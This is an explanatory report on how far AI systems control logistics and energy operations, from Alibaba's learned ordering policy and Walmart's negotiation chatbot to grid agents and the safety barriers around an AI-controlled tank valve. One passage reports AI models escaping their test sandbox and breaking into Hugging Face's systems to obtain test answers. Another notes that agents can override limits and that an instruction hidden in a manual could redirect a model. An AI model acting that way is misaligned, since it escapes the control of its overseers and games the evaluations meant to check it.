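Reinforcement learning can take over the step from forecast to order. Since October 2025, a single learned policy has set the reorder quantity for every product that the Chinese company Alibaba itself owns and sells on its Tmall shopping site. The policy covers over 100,000 products in about 20 main warehouses, or more than a million separate stock levels, according to *DeepStock* (2026), a paper by Xie, Hao and colleagues, several of whom work for Alibaba.

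The policy is a neural network that takes as input the stock on hand, incoming shipments, past sales, demand forecasts, upcoming promotions and social media trends. It outputs a target, and the software subtracts the existing stock from it. Without this subtraction, the network would have to learn that a full warehouse needs no more goods. It might not learn this well if the training settings were badly chosen, and each training run takes Alibaba about 24 hours.

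Columbia Business School, where one of the researchers teaches, calls the subtraction one of the system's guardrails. The word is misleading, because Xie and colleagues explain that the network could in principle learn to undo the subtraction. It makes sensible orders easier to learn but doesn't prevent bad ones. An operating limit would have to be a cap that the network can't change, such as a maximum order size.

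Alibaba scores the policy on the share of days that end with the product out of stock and the average time that goods stay in the warehouse. In its tests, it treated the first as twice as important as the second. It doesn't score in dollars per missing unit because it can't see how many customers gave up when a product had sold out. Staff set goals for service and stock turnover in the company's operational software, which automatically converts them into weights in the reward. Alibaba also tries to retrain the policy about every six weeks on the latest 90 days of data.

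The benefits are smaller than the first results suggested. In a pilot in July 2024, goods spent 9.5 fewer days in the warehouse, but Alibaba had picked products with a lot of room for improvement. After the main rollout in April 2025, Alibaba compared the new policy with a simulation of the old software. Imported goods spent one day less in the warehouse and domestic goods two days less, and they sold out about as often as in the simulation. Alibaba estimates that this saves about 13 million yuan ($1.8 million) a year in capital costs on stock worth 5 billion yuan.

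Alibaba's buyers could once ignore the software's recommendations. *AI vs. human buyers* describes how the company began to explore making those recommendations final. In a trial from August 2020 to November 2021, algorithms made the final decisions for some products and people for others, according to Chicago Booth's *When Retail Buyers Panic, A.I. Keeps Calm*. Algorithms did best with slow sellers such as toilet brushes, which took up a lot of buyers' time and brought in little money. People continued to handle fast sellers, frequently promoted products and conversations with suppliers.

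The trial also showed that human judgement can make a crisis worse. During the pandemic, buyers placed larger orders than the algorithms did, yet their products sold out more often. Suppliers took longer to deliver large orders when every retailer wanted more, and the algorithms allowed for this delay better than the buyers. By the end of the trial, algorithms were restocking more than half of Tmall's products. Four years later, Alibaba extended learned ordering to all of its own stock, having first used it for decisions with little at stake.

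### Amazon and Walmart

Amazon had already made a similar change. In the early 2010s it ran months-long trials in which algorithms ordered some products and staff ordered others. Staff could override the algorithms but rarely did. Around 2014 the company made entire product categories "100% automated", according to Amazon Science's *Solving some of the largest, most complex operations problems*. It extended the system across its retail business over the next few years.

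Former insiders say that overriding the software became harder over time. At first, a manager who heard that a brand was planning a big advertising campaign could just increase the order, people familiar with the matter told the Los Angeles Times (2018). Later, managers could still override the software but had to justify doing so, and the company's push to automate made them reluctant to try.

Software does not decide everything Amazon stocks. About 60% of sales in its store came through a service for independent sellers, who choose for themselves what to send to Amazon's warehouses, how much and at what price. Amazon Science gives no figure for the share of the company's own orders that nobody reviews. TheWrap's *How Amazon Uses AI to Automate Work at Its Corporate Headquarters* says that forecasting, purchasing and inventory planning are done with the help of automation or entirely by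 it, but does not say how much is fully automated. Amazon says its system forecasts demand for more than 400 million products a day.

Amazon's program also has to keep its orders within warehouse capacity. Amazon Science's *The evolution of Amazon’s inventory planning system* explains that it does this by attaching a cost to storage space and to the flow of goods at each site. In the shop example, if the warehouse were nearly full and the program charged an extra $1.50 for each surplus unit, the surplus cost would rise to $2.50. The program would then cover 62% of outcomes instead of 80%, and would stock 106 units instead of 117 without a manager reducing the order.

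People at Amazon now intervene less in individual orders than in the system that produces them. Between 2018 and 2020 they tested the current system in three experiments on the live business. One of the scientists recalled that most things didn't work as expected in the second. The team fixed the faults and ran the third experiment before the system went live. Hundreds of staff also answer questions from sellers and others who want to know, for example, why they suddenly have more stock. Finding the answers takes a lot of manual investigation, so Amazon can change the system much more easily than it can explain an individual decision.

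Amazon has tested reinforcement learning for ordering too. In *Deep Inventory Management* (2022), which Xie and colleagues cite as Amazon's work, a learned policy held about 12% less stock than the existing system without a significant change in revenue. A later paper, *Learning an Inventory Control Policy with General Inventory Arrival Dynamics* (2023), reports three trials at a large online retailer that covered thousands of products and lasted several months. In two of them, the learned policies scored 2.7% and 3.5% better than an ordinary base-stock policy by holding more stock. How much stock a learned policy holds depends on the costs its designers give it.

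Walmart has published less detail. Its Self-Healing Inventory program finds stores with too much of a product and automatically redirects supply to stores that need it. Walmart (2025) says the program has saved more than $55 million, a small sum for a company with yearly sales of over $600 billion. The company doesn't say how many of these transfers an employee checks, so its account is good evidence that the software acts but little evidence of how closely people supervise it.

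### What happens when a person checks every order

Some supermarkets use the same kind of software to advise employees. *Discretion in Automated Supermarket Replenishment* examines an upmarket European chain where one employee per product group in each store sees every proposed order and confirms or changes it. It covers packaged meat and ready-made meals, which spoil quickly. In the first three stores, employees confirmed about 79% of the proposals unchanged, reduced 16% and increased 6%.

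An employee may well have information that the software lacks, for instance that customers are going away for the holidays. But the researchers also found that employees made a systematic mistake with products that had recently sold out. Suppose a shop has 60 ready meals and sells the last one at 3 p.m. The software accounts for the customers who came later and estimates demand at, say, 80. The employee sees sales of 60, thinks the new proposal is too high and cuts it, and the shelf is soon empty again. Employees reduced 21% of the proposals for recently sold-out products, compared with 15% of the others, and these reductions were especially likely to lead to another shortage.

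When the researchers simulated blocking such reductions in two other stores, there were fewer shortages and only slightly higher storage costs. This is a good reason to limit some overrides, though the evidence comes from five stores and two kinds of food. *Ordering Behavior in Retail Stores and Implications for Automated Replenishment* (2010), an earlier study of another supermarket chain, found that managers there also consistently changed the software's proposals, mostly by ordering sooner than it advised. It suggested that managers might know about costs the software ignored. Removing people from ordering could therefore prevent some mistakes but also lose useful knowledge.

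### Why only 10% say they trust AI to decide

Surveys seem to contradict this automatic ordering. In January 2026, the research company Researchscape surveyed 514 leaders in retail, manufacturing and wholesale for RELEX, which sells supply-chain software. Only 10% would trust AI with decisions that no person reviews, while 54% preferred AI to recommend and people to decide. Researchscape weighted the answers by the size of each country's economy, according to Abasto's *RELEX Report*.

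The 10% is hard to interpret because published accounts describe it differently. The Shelby Report (2026) says that these leaders would trust AI to make "fully independent supply chain decisions". RELEX's *Supply chain AI in 2026* (2026) refers first to "critical decisions without human review" and later to people comfortable letting AI make "some decisions solo". A manager could easily reject the first two and accept the third. All three describe what people would trust AI to do, not what their companies' software already does.

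The word "AI" causes even more confusion. RELEX says that many people hear it and think only of chatbots, and that some of the 15% of companies with no plans for AI may already use it without realising. RELEX has used a specialised form of AI for 20 years, and its *Replenishment and allocation* page advertises "up to 100%" automated store ordering. The company can therefore truthfully report that few customers trust AI to make decisions, while selling them software that places their orders.

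Automatic ordering is also old enough that many of the people who use it don't think of it as AI. In July 2006 a Swiss company was promising to automate 95% of retailers' orders (McClain, 2006, *Automated Ordering*). In 2017 the British grocer Morrisons was adopting machine-learning software to order 26,000 products in all 491 of its stores (Chain Store Age, 2017, *Supermarket chain taps AI to improve automated replenishment*). These examples show that buying software to place orders without review was normal long before the current enthusiasm for AI, though the advertised figures are upper limits or plans, not the share of orders that retailers actually automated.

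Loose wording can also inflate the figures. GEP's *How Far Will AI Agents Go?*, co-produced by a seller of purchasing software, reports that 40% of firms surveyed in early 2025 said they were using AI agents in roles that cross departments. An "agent" in such a survey might place orders or only summarise emails. A more useful question for both surveys would have been what share of last month's orders went out without anyone looking at them.

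### Software that negotiates and books freight

An order also needs a price and terms. Walmart has over 100,000 suppliers, and around 20% of them had signed standard terms, often without negotiation. *How Walmart Automated Supplier Negotiations* (Van Hoek, DeWitt and colleagues) explains that hiring more buyers to negotiate with these small suppliers would have cost more than it gained. Walmart therefore tried a chatbot, made by the company Pactum, that negotiates by text with a person at the supplier.

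Such a chatbot trades one term against another. It might offer a supplier a longer contract if Walmart can pay after 45 days instead of 30. If the supplier refuses, the chatbot might propose 40 days and a small discount. Walmart's staff decide beforehand which terms the chatbot may trade and within what limits.

A three-month pilot in Canada involved 89 suppliers and five buyers and covered purchases such as shopping carts and fleet services, not goods for sale. ProcureCon, quoting a *Harvard Business Review* article, reports that the chatbot reached agreement with 64% of the suppliers invited, against a target of 20%. Walmart employees co-wrote the article. The agreement rate doesn't measure how good the terms were, since a chatbot that conceded everything would reach agreement with nearly every supplier.

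Companies differ in whether a human must approve the final deal. According to MIT CTL's *How AI Is Reshaping Supplier Negotiations*, software at the shipping company Maersk got better prices after several rounds with the same supplier, but a human expert approves the final agreement. Walmart uses AI to agree restocking terms for cheap, frequently bought items without human approval. MIT CTL calls this "fully autonomous", but adds that such systems work within guardrails. Walmart has delegated control over these deals, and choosing cheap items keeps the cost of a bad deal low.

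Freight brokers use similar software to match loads with trucks. When a customer asks for a price from Chicago to Dallas, the program calculates one from recent loads, fuel costs and available trucks. If the customer accepts, it can book the load and look for a carrier. C.H. Robinson, a large US broker, announced in 2025 that its AI agents had completed more than three million shipping tasks, including over a million price quotes. Most tasks in a freight office are small, such as reading an email or entering an appointment, so the total doesn't show how many trucks the software booked without an employee.

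Spending limits can fail even when the software obeys them. *Redesigning Supply Chains for Autonomous AI Agents* (Zhang, 2026) describes a hypothetical program that buys a commodity during a brief price spike. Every purchase is within its permitted range, but the invoices come in 12% above the expected cost, and the buyer and supplier disagree about whether the program had authority to pay that much. In another hypothetical example, a program switches to a second supplier of electronic parts with a different warranty, and nobody notices until defects increase. Real limits have the same weakness because people write them for the situations they anticipate, and a program may act in others.

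Zhang recommends that before companies let software buy anything, they program the purchasing system with spending limits, approved suppliers, rules for substitutes and conditions for calling in a person. She also wants them to keep enough records to reconstruct each decision. Both recommendations are sensible. The records matter more as orders increase, because buyers won't know why an order was placed if they never saw it.

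### Warehouse robots

Companies restrict moving machines much more tightly than purchasing software because a vehicle that hits someone does irreversible harm, while a retailer can often cancel a bad order or sell the surplus at a discount.

In warehouses, "automated" mostly describes the equipment. Quartz reports that machines now handle nearly 50% of the volume in Walmart's e-commerce warehouses, and that 23 of the company's 42 regional distribution centres are at some stage of being refitted. These figures measure the amount of machinery, without distinguishing a conveyor belt that follows fixed rules from a robot directed by a learned program.

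Amazon has the largest known fleet of warehouse robots. In July 2025 it announced that it had deployed one million robots across more than 300 sites. Many of them slide under a set of shelves, lift it and carry it to a worker who picks out the product. They drive in a fenced area and find their way by markers on the floor, while central software assigns their jobs and routes. Amazon said that a new AI model called DeepFleet would reduce the robots' travel time by 10%. AI helps direct these robots, and employees don't approve individual routes.

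When a product falls off a shelf and blocks the way, the robots can't pick it up, so a trained worker puts on a vest that makes nearby robots slow down or stop, walks into their fenced area and removes it. Some newer robots, such as Amazon's Proteus, work outside the fence. They carry carts through areas where people walk, and stop or steer around anyone in their path. In both cases the software is designed to get customers' orders to the right place on time, and staff can halt the robots when something goes wrong.

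### Container terminals

Automated container terminals do the same with much heavier loads. At Maasvlakte II in Rotterdam, which APM Terminals opened in 2015, driverless electric vehicles carry containers between the quay and the storage yard, where automatic cranes stack them. The terminal was built to handle 2.7 million standard containers a year, and an expansion under way in 2025 is due to add about two million more.

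The vehicles follow transponders buried in the ground, and people must stay out of the area while the vehicles are running. Much of this requires careful scheduling but no machine learning, because the software always has a record of where each vehicle and container should be. The least predictable step is lifting a container off a ship that is moving with the water. Operators in a control room supervise the quay cranes by camera and take over for the difficult parts. Dockworkers still secure the containers on board by hand.

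If a vehicle breaks down, staff can close off part of the area and send someone in to repair it. A failure of the central software is much worse. In June 2017 the NotPetya malware spread through the computers of Maersk, which owns APM Terminals, and stopped work at the terminal for days. The vehicles were undamaged, but without the software staff had no practical way to direct them.

### Mine trains

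Since 2018, the mining company Rio Tinto has used driverless trains to carry iron ore from its mines to its ports on its own railway in the Pilbara, a remote region of Western Australia. Controllers supervise the system, called AutoHaul, from Perth, about 1,500 kilometres away. It uses some 200 locomotives on more than 1,700 kilometres of track. A typical train is about 2.4 kilometres long and carries around 28,000 tonnes.

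A train is easier to automate than a truck because it runs on rails and doesn't need steering. The signalling system sets how far each train may travel, and an onboard computer controls the speed and brakes so that the train stops within that distance. Fixed rules can do nearly all of this, so one of the world's largest driverless transport systems, a railway, is a weak example of AI. Human controllers decide which trains run and can stop them remotely.

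The system works well as long as the track ahead matches the computers' data. A loaded train needs well over a kilometre to stop, so if a camera detects an obstacle a few hundred metres ahead, braking can only reduce the damage. In May 2024 one of the driverless trains hit stationary wagons near Karratha and derailed. Nobody was hurt. Controllers in Perth can stop a train when they know about a danger, but a crew may have to travel for hours to repair a train in the desert.

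### Trucks on public roads

Driverless trucks share public motorways with unpredictable drivers, so they depend on machine learning much more than trains or terminal vehicles do. Their software has to recognise a car, a pedestrian or a piece of burst tyre from camera, radar and laser measurements, and predict how each will move.

Aurora, an American company, began commercial deliveries without a human driver between Dallas and Houston in May 2025, and by October its trucks had driven more than 100,000 driverless miles. This is impressive engineering, but it provides very little evidence about safety. Large trucks in the United States are involved in one or two fatal crashes per 100 million miles, so even trucks ten times as dangerous would probably have driven that far without one.

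Aurora decides which routes its trucks may use and in which conditions. At first they drove only by day and in good weather, and Aurora added night driving a few months later. When a truck signals for help, staff in a remote centre can respond, for example by confirming a way around a closed lane, but they don't steer it. The software has to keep the truck safe on its own until they respond. If a sensor fails or conditions go beyond what Aurora permits, the software is meant to pull the truck over and stop.

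A few weeks after the launch, Aurora put people back in the driver's seat because PACCAR, which made the trucks, asked it to. Aurora said these observers didn't drive. Its software was therefore making the same decisions as before, but a supplier had changed the conditions it operated under.

### Ships that still have crews

Crewless cargo ships have progressed less than their publicity suggests. The best-known is the *Yara Birkeland*, an 80-metre electric ship that has carried fertiliser for the Norwegian company Yara since 2022. It holds about 120 standard containers and sails a short coastal route between Yara's factory at Porsgrunn and the port of Brevik.

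The cargo ship *Yara Birkeland* was meant to sail with a crew for about two years of testing and then without one, supervised from a control centre on shore. By 2025 it was still sailing with a small crew, who can take over if a fishing boat crosses its path or a machine fails. Without a crew, software could stop the ship or hold it in position and alert the shore, but nobody would be there to put out a fire or free a jammed rudder. The ship is therefore better evidence that software can navigate a familiar route than that a cargo ship can manage without people.

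## Are general-purpose AI agents being given access to the controls?

The AI controller at Yokkaichi only sets two valves, whereas a general-purpose AI agent can take on different jobs. Developers build it on a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, and it plans and takes several steps towards a goal that somebody states in words. The same agent could summarise a refinery's maintenance records and also run one of the refinery's pumps, if the owner connected it to the pump.

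### How an agent acts

A language model only produces text. To turn it into an agent, developers surround it with ordinary software and a list of tools, which are small programs that the model can ask the software to run. Suppose the engineers with the 3-metre tank give an agent one tool that reads the level and another that moves the outlet valve. An operator asks it in writing to keep the level near 3 metres without sudden changes in flow. Then:

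1. The model asks for the level. The software runs the reading tool and returns 3.4 metres.
2. The model works out what to do and asks to open the valve to 60%.
3. The software checks whether the agent may do this, and either sends the command or refuses.
4. The model reads the result and chooses its next step, which might be another reading, a search of the maintenance records or a message to the operator.

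This agent has to decide how to weigh a steady level against a steady flow by interpreting the words "near" and "sudden". Engineers set that trade-off with a number in an MPC program and with the reward in reinforcement learning. The agent also has to work out its own steps, because nobody has listed them.

This freedom makes agents attractive to plant owners. When a fault falls outside a plant's programmed logic, operators have to read alarms, procedures and diagrams to find a safe way to keep the plant running. *A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents* (Vyas, Gill and colleagues, 2026) proposes using a language model to plan such recoveries, with a separate program checking every proposal before any equipment moves.

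If the engineers remove the valve tool, the same agent becomes an advisory system. Its permissions are therefore a better guide to what it can do than the label "agent", which people use very loosely. Haufe points out that Germany's energy agency uses the word for grid-control components that cooperate under fixed rules, while the country's cybersecurity agency uses it for software built on a language model. Yokogawa uses it for the reinforcement-learning controllers at the Fadhili gas plant, which fit neither definition but do command equipment.

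The permission check has to be in the software because a language model can't reliably tell a document's contents from an instruction hidden in it. If a supplier's manual contained a sentence that read like an order to open the valve, the model might follow it. Without a tool that moves the valve, the worst the model could do is give bad advice.

### From reading to writing

The systems below run from no write access to command over real equipment.

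| System | Stage in 2026 | What it can change |
|---|---|---|
| GridCompanion, for grid control rooms | Pilots | Nothing on the grid |
| EPRI's agents for local grids | Early research | Nothing on a live grid yet |
| Amazon's agents at Duke Energy | In use | Data and simulations for grid-connection studies |
| Planning software at a German grid company | Pilot | Planning data |
| Kraken's customer-service agents | In use | Customer accounts |
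| An agent at an air-handling test plant | Research | Set points of real equipment |

GridCompanion is a control-room agent from the German research institute Fraunhofer IOSB-AST. An operator types a question, and the agent chooses among fixed analysis programs, runs them and presents the results, for example to help explain a fault. According to the institute's *KI-Assistenz für die Netzleitwarte* (2026), the agent runs on the grid company's own computers without an internet connection, and it reads data from the control system but can't send anything back. A wrong answer could still mislead an operator, but it would affect the grid only if the operator acted on it. Munich's municipal utility, one of three pilot customers, is trying the agent on a local test platform, where its first task is to help calculate power flows.

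Engineers at two gas power plants limited what their AI agent could decide for itself. *Deploying a Control-Logic LLM Assistant in Air-Gapped Power Plants* (Fu and Gabriel, 2026) describes an assistant that answers questions about how a plant's control logic fits together. In an early version, the language model planned its own searches using eight permitted operations. Fu and Gabriel then replaced that planning with fixed sequences. On 40 test questions, the fixed version processed a twentieth as much text, typically answered in a third of the time and retrieved the same records on every repeat. In the final design, the model only explains the evidence and classifies questions that the other software can't classify.

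Large makers of control systems also mostly sell AI tools that give advice. Emerson's new agents for power and water plants "work autonomously in the background", according to Automation World's *Emerson Expands Ovation AI Portfolio with New Intelligent Agents*, but they produce recommendations. One looks for badly tuned control loops and sends its evidence to an engineer. Honeywell's assistant, which Chevron and TotalEnergies piloted, predicted problems an average of 5 to 10 minutes before the usual alarm, according to Automation World's *Honeywell Releases AI Industrial Operations Technology* (2026), but the warning helps only if an operator acts on it.

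At Duke Energy, a large US power company, Amazon's agents prepare data and run simulations for grid-connection studies. Amazon says data preparation now takes hours instead of about two weeks, according to T&D World. Duke's engineers direct the studies and make the final decisions. The agents can't open a breaker, but a bad study could eventually lead to a power plant being connected to a line too weak for it. There is plenty of time to catch such a mistake, since US projects that started operating in 2025 had spent a median of more than five years in the connection process.

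Final approval protects the grid only if the engineers check the agent's work. At a US national laboratory, Tsybina, Konjicija and Peles (2026) built a typical grid-planning agent for *Agentic Artificial Intelligence for Power Systems* and set it six tasks of increasing difficulty on simulated grids of four sizes. It solved the two easiest tasks, on the two smaller grids. With an OpenAI model it succeeded in every attempt at those tasks, but with a DeepSeek model it left out part of the specified load in half its attempts at the easiest task. Both models also made unrequested recommendations, such as the cheapest option, that didn't match the simulator's numbers, an error that an engineer in a hurry could easily miss.

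These results will soon be out of date because the team has partly fixed the ordinary code around the model that caused the failures on the largest grids, and OpenAI has released stronger models. But Tsybina and colleagues also found that few studies report results from agents in actual use, and even fewer publish code that others can check.

RTE, the French grid company, is testing a similar arrangement. *Orchestrating Power Grid Studies with Multi-Agent AI and MCP Servers* (Picault and Goubet, 2026) describes 34 tools that let an agent load a model of the grid, change it and simulate the loss of a line. The agent can disconnect a power line only in the simulation. Picault and Goubet, who work at RTE, want the available tools to depend on the user's role and a person to validate critical actions.

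The German planning pilot changes real records, but it has less freedom than most people would expect of an agent. The language model reads scanned documents, a fixed procedure determines what the software then requests or writes, and staff check the result. Haufe describes a possible next stage in which the model would decide which step was needed and carry it out without fresh approval. A mistake in planning data can have physical consequences later, for instance if a crew digs using an outdated cable plan.

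Kraken's agents are more widely used but are further removed from grid operations. They handle identity checks, house moves and meter readings, according to Kraken's *Agentic Customer Service*. At one large energy company, they went live four weeks after the project started and later grew to cover 1.3 million customer accounts (Kraken, 2026). They can start only approved workflows, so a mistake would probably mean a wrong bill or a misplaced account.

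The 1.3 million figure counts accounts, so it doesn't show how many requests the agents resolved without human involvement. Kraken also makes the software that schedules car charging for Octopus, but it describes these agents as working only in customer service.

Research on agents for local grids is at a much earlier stage. In July the US Department of Energy announced 278 AI projects, including EPRI's "Scalable Agentic Grid Engine" for distribution systems. Another, led by Siemens Energy, would rank ways of switching lines, and operators would review each recommendation before acting. Nearly all the awards fund a first phase that tests whether an idea works, according to POWER.

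### Agents that command equipment

The clearest example of a language-model agent controlling real machinery is at a test plant. *Narrow and Deep* (2026) describes an agent that is allowed to change set points on a system supplying very dry air, like that used in industrial dry rooms. The chiller and other machines are commercial equipment, not laboratory models.

Every command goes through one piece of software that the agent can't bypass. It checks whether the agent may change that setting, whether the value is in range and whether a person has changed something recently, presumably so that the agent doesn't work against an operator. It also limits the size of each step, the total change per hour and the time between changes. Suppose the engineers allow a water temperature of 6°C to 12°C, in steps of one degree, and the agent tries to raise it from 7°C to 10°C. The software rejects the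 command because the step is too large, even though 10°C is in range. The agent could request 8°C instead, but would then have to wait before requesting 9°C. The software records every request, including those it rejects.

Other researchers have put language models directly into control loops. *From Detection to Action* (2026) reviews experiments in which models chose thermostat and fan settings or adjusted industrial equipment to regulate temperature. Ordinary controllers do these jobs quickly and cheaply, so the experiments mainly show that a language model can be connected to the controls.

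An AI agent can miss serious faults even when its commands are limited. The Swedish research institute RISE had agents monitor a simulated timber kiln, where they could diagnose faults and request actions within set limits. When a moisture sensor gradually began to give false readings, none of the AI models detected the fault, according to Elektroniktidningen's *Ingen AI-agent upptäckte den felaktiga sensorn*. The simulated timber was ruined without a single alarm. Joakim Eriksson, who built the simulator, said an agent is "precisely as dangerous as its tools let it act".

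Among working grids, AI comes closest to command in Shenzhen, where a large model has helped run the city's grid control centre for a year. It filters the alarms, so a dispatcher on the local network sees fewer than 50 a day instead of about 750. The model has no access to breakers, but it still has a good deal of influence, because a dispatcher can't respond to an alarm that it has wrongly removed. It also checks switching orders in under 20 seconds, a job that used to take a person half an hour.

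This year the Shenzhen model also became part of the system that automatically restores power after local faults. The Chinese newspaper 科技日报's *国内首个超大城市电网调度大模型“天璇-灵曦”在深圳运行满周年* (2026) doesn't explain whether the model chooses which switches to move or only helps prepare the strategy. When the model forecasts an overload, the city's virtual power plant centre immediately requests a specific amount of help from companies that manage chargers, air conditioners and batteries. The article doesn't mention anyone approving these requests. If nobody does, the model's forecasts already trigger changes in demand, although the companies decide how to make them.

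A dispatch agent in Xiong'an, a new city near Beijing, works under stricter rules. It can propose ways to reroute power within a minute of a serious fault, but each instruction needs a safety check, a person's confirmation and a log entry, according to 李 (2026) in *雄安有个“电力智能管家”*.

In logistics, language-model agents book loads and negotiate prices, while other software drives the cranes and trains. No energy or logistics company appears to have publicly described a language-model agent with standing authority to command its main equipment.

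Timo Lindfors, who runs the networks business of the IT firm Advania, gave a similar answer in November 2026, telling ETN that he knew of no Finnish industrial network where AI makes changes without human approval. This is weak evidence, since Advania mainly sees its own customers' networks and factory operators have no reason to announce experiments. Lindfors was also talking about the data networks that connect industrial equipment, so his answer might not cover an AI that moved a valve without changing the network.

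### What keeps agents away from physical plant

There are good reasons to worry even without a confirmed case. A goal stated in words doesn't specify how to reach it, so a capable agent may use methods that nobody thought to forbid. It can also override the limits people set while pursuing exactly the goal they gave it. OpenAI (2026) reported that in July 2026, AI models it was testing for hacking ability escaped their restricted test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to get the answers to the test.

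Taking control of a refinery would require more than a similar break-in. Plants usually keep their control systems on a separate network, so an agent on an office computer should have no way to reach a valve. An intruder would also have to learn which of thousands of signals moves which machine, and get past interlocks that don't depend on the control system. Operators who noticed the intruder could disconnect it or shut the plant down. A break-in could still cause damage, which is much easier than keeping control of a plant whose staff are trying to take it back.

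The separation between general-purpose AI models and industrial controls is weakening, partly because the models are getting better at crossing it. In laboratory tests by the consulting firm Booz Allen Hamilton, AI models reached industrial equipment and made it move, with a person approving each physical step, according to InfoCom's *Η Booz Allen προειδοποιεί για ταχύτατες επιθέσεις AI σε βιομηχανικά συστήματα* (2026).

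Companies are also deliberately connecting AI agents to control systems. Inductive Automation, which makes the SCADA software Ignition, is adding a module through which agents can connect to it. According to the company's *MCP Module Early Access*, the early version contains no ready-made tools, so each customer decides what an agent may read or change. An unofficial connector from nodeblue-ai does include tools that can change values on a running plant. They are off by default, and the instructions warn that they can move real equipment, but a user can enable them with one option when starting the program. People outside such a plant would not know whether its agent could only advise or could also change values.

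Suppliers' plans are similar. In October, Schneider Electric, NVIDIA and Hewlett Packard Enterprise announced industrial agents that would "recommend or initiate corrective actions" but leave critical decisions to staff (Chemical Processing's *Schneider Electric, NVIDIA and HPE Develop Industrial AI Agents*). "Initiate" could mean anything from opening a repair ticket to stopping a pump. In 2025, ADNOC and Microsoft said they would develop agents "to drive autonomous operations" (WAM's *ADNOC, Masdar, XRG, Microsoft to advance AI for energy, energy for AI*). A year later, ADNOC's separate deal with OpenAI began with planning oil fields and estimating what each barrel is worth, and Gulf News' *ADNOC tasks OpenAI agents with valuing every oil barrel* reports that people will oversee consequential decisions.

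The need for fast responses is a weaker reason to give AI agents control than it may seem. Todd Hay of PNNL told AZoM that people can't keep up with data centres, whose demand can change within tens of milliseconds. A language model that takes seconds to answer can't keep up either, so the fastest actions will need other kinds of automation. Agents are better suited to slower problems that require a lot of reading, such as an unfamiliar fault, and these often leave time to ask an operator.

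Access will therefore probably widen gradually, through small permissions. A Chinese research team has proposed starting grid agents on low-risk tasks and expanding their control in stages as they prove reliable (朱, 2026, *新研究提出大模型智能体电网调度框架*). In industrial networks, Lindfors wants an AI to present a plan for undoing each change before making it, and he expects companies to loosen the limits as long as things go well.

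## What limits an AI controller, and can its supervisors really intervene?

Companies that let an AI command equipment rely on other machinery and people to catch its mistakes. In a well-designed plant, a bad command has to get past several barriers before it hurts anyone. Engineers developed most of these barriers long before AI, because ordinary controllers and operators make mistakes too.

### One bad command

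Suppose an AI controls the outlet valve of the tank whose liquid level should stay at 3 metres, and one night it sends a command to close the valve completely. The tank is 5 metres high, and liquid keeps flowing in at half a cubic metre per minute.

The operating limits are the first barrier to the command. The control system accepts only openings between 10% and 90%, so it holds the valve at 10%. Some liquid still gets out, and the level rises by about 4 centimetres a minute instead of 5. The table shows when each later barrier would act if all the earlier ones had failed.

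| Barrier | Level | Minutes after the command | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control system | 3.5 m | 12.5 | It disconnects the AI and goes back to the simple rule, which opens the valve to 70% |
| Alarm | 3.8 m | 20 | It sounds in the control room |
| Operator | 3.8 to 4.5 m | 20 to 37.5 | The operator opens the valve by hand or stops the inflow |
| Interlock | 4.5 m | 37.5 | A separate switch shuts the inlet |
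| Overflow pipe | 4.8 m | 45 | The liquid runs into a basin |

None of these barriers depends on the AI, and neither do the operating limits if they are in the control system. If the limits exist only in the AI's program, a fault that produces a bad command may also disable them.

Each barrier has its own weaknesses. The 10% limit slowed the rise but didn't stop it, because engineers had set it wide enough for unusual days. Limits of 40% and 60% would slow the rise to 1 centimetre a minute, so the level would take two and a half hours to reach the interlock. But they would also prevent the AI from opening the valve far enough to handle a large surge.

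Limits can also change with the state of the plant. *Analyzing State of Operators and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (Abbas, Amazu and colleagues, 2024) describes an advisory system in which a reinforcement-learning program calculates an exact setting and a separate model, built from expert knowledge, calculates an acceptable range. If the setting falls outside the range, the operator sees only the range.

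The control system can disconnect the AI only if engineers have defined misbehaviour, in this case as a level above 3.5 metres. Stewart and colleagues report that some utilities also run a "watchdog", which monitors the AI's input data and processing time and raises an alert when something seems wrong. It should detect a program that has stalled, but it may miss one that quickly makes a bad decision.

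An alarm is of little use if it sounds at the same time as 200 others. An interlock rarely acts, so it can be broken for months before anyone finds out. If its switch fails about once in 50 years and technicians test it every year, it will be broken for an average of half a year in every 50, which gives it a 1% chance of failing when the plant needs it. Testing it only every five years raises that chance to 5%.

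The overflow pipe has no electronics, and neither does the spring-loaded relief valve that does a similar job on a pressurised vessel. Dirt or corrosion can still block them. They may also be too small if the plant now handles more material than its designers planned for, which could happen if an AI has been raising production.

### When one fault defeats several barriers

Engineers can estimate the remaining risk by multiplying together the chances that each barrier fails, a method called layer of protection analysis. Say the AI sends a command like this once a year. Disconnecting the AI fails one time in 10, and so does the alarm together with the operator. The interlock and the overflow pipe each fail one time in 100. Liquid then spills over the rim this often:

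1 × 1/10 × 1/10 × 1/100 × 1/100 = 1/1,000,000 per year, or once in a million years

This calculation is correct only if the barriers fail independently, and a bad measurement can defeat several at once. Stewart and colleagues mention that a "0" in a grid company's data might mean that a sensor is offline. Suppose the AI closed the valve because the tank's level sensor had died and the control system had recorded a level of 0 metres. The simple rule uses the same sensor, so it would keep the valve as nearly closed as the limits allow. The high-level alarm would stay silent. A low-level alarm might sound instead, which could persuade the operator to leave the valve shut. Only the interlock, which has its own switch, and the overflow pipe would still work:

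1 × 1/100 × 1/100 = 1/10,000 per year

If the sensor failed this way once a year, a spill would be 100 times as likely as before, even though nobody had removed a barrier. Control systems detect many dead sensors, but a sensor that sticks at a believable value is harder to catch. Comparing its reading with other measurements helps. On a grid, for example, a dip in voltage and frequency across the whole network is probably a real disturbance, while a dip at a single sensor may be a bad reading.

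Something similar happened in December 2005 at Buncefield, a fuel depot north of London, without any AI. The gauge on a petrol tank stuck while a pipeline was filling the tank, so the operators saw a steady level and the alarms that relied on the gauge didn't sound. A separate high-level switch should have stopped the flow, but it failed because nobody had fitted the padlock that held its test lever in the working position. The people who installed and maintained the switch didn't know what the padlock was for. The tank overflowed, and the petrol vapour exploded and injured more than 40 people.

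### What an operator needs

In the tank example, the operator is the only barrier that can deal with a situation nobody planned for. Operators need time, information, authority and practice to do this.

The tank operator has 17.5 minutes between the alarm and the interlock. That is probably enough, since process safety engineers commonly want at least about ten minutes before they will count on an operator to respond. With much less time, an operator in the control room effectively can't serve as a safeguard.

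The operator also has to know what the equipment is doing. During the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, a relief valve opened as intended and then stuck open. A light on the control panel showed only that a signal to close the valve had been sent. For more than two hours, the operators thought the valve was shut while the reactor lost cooling water.

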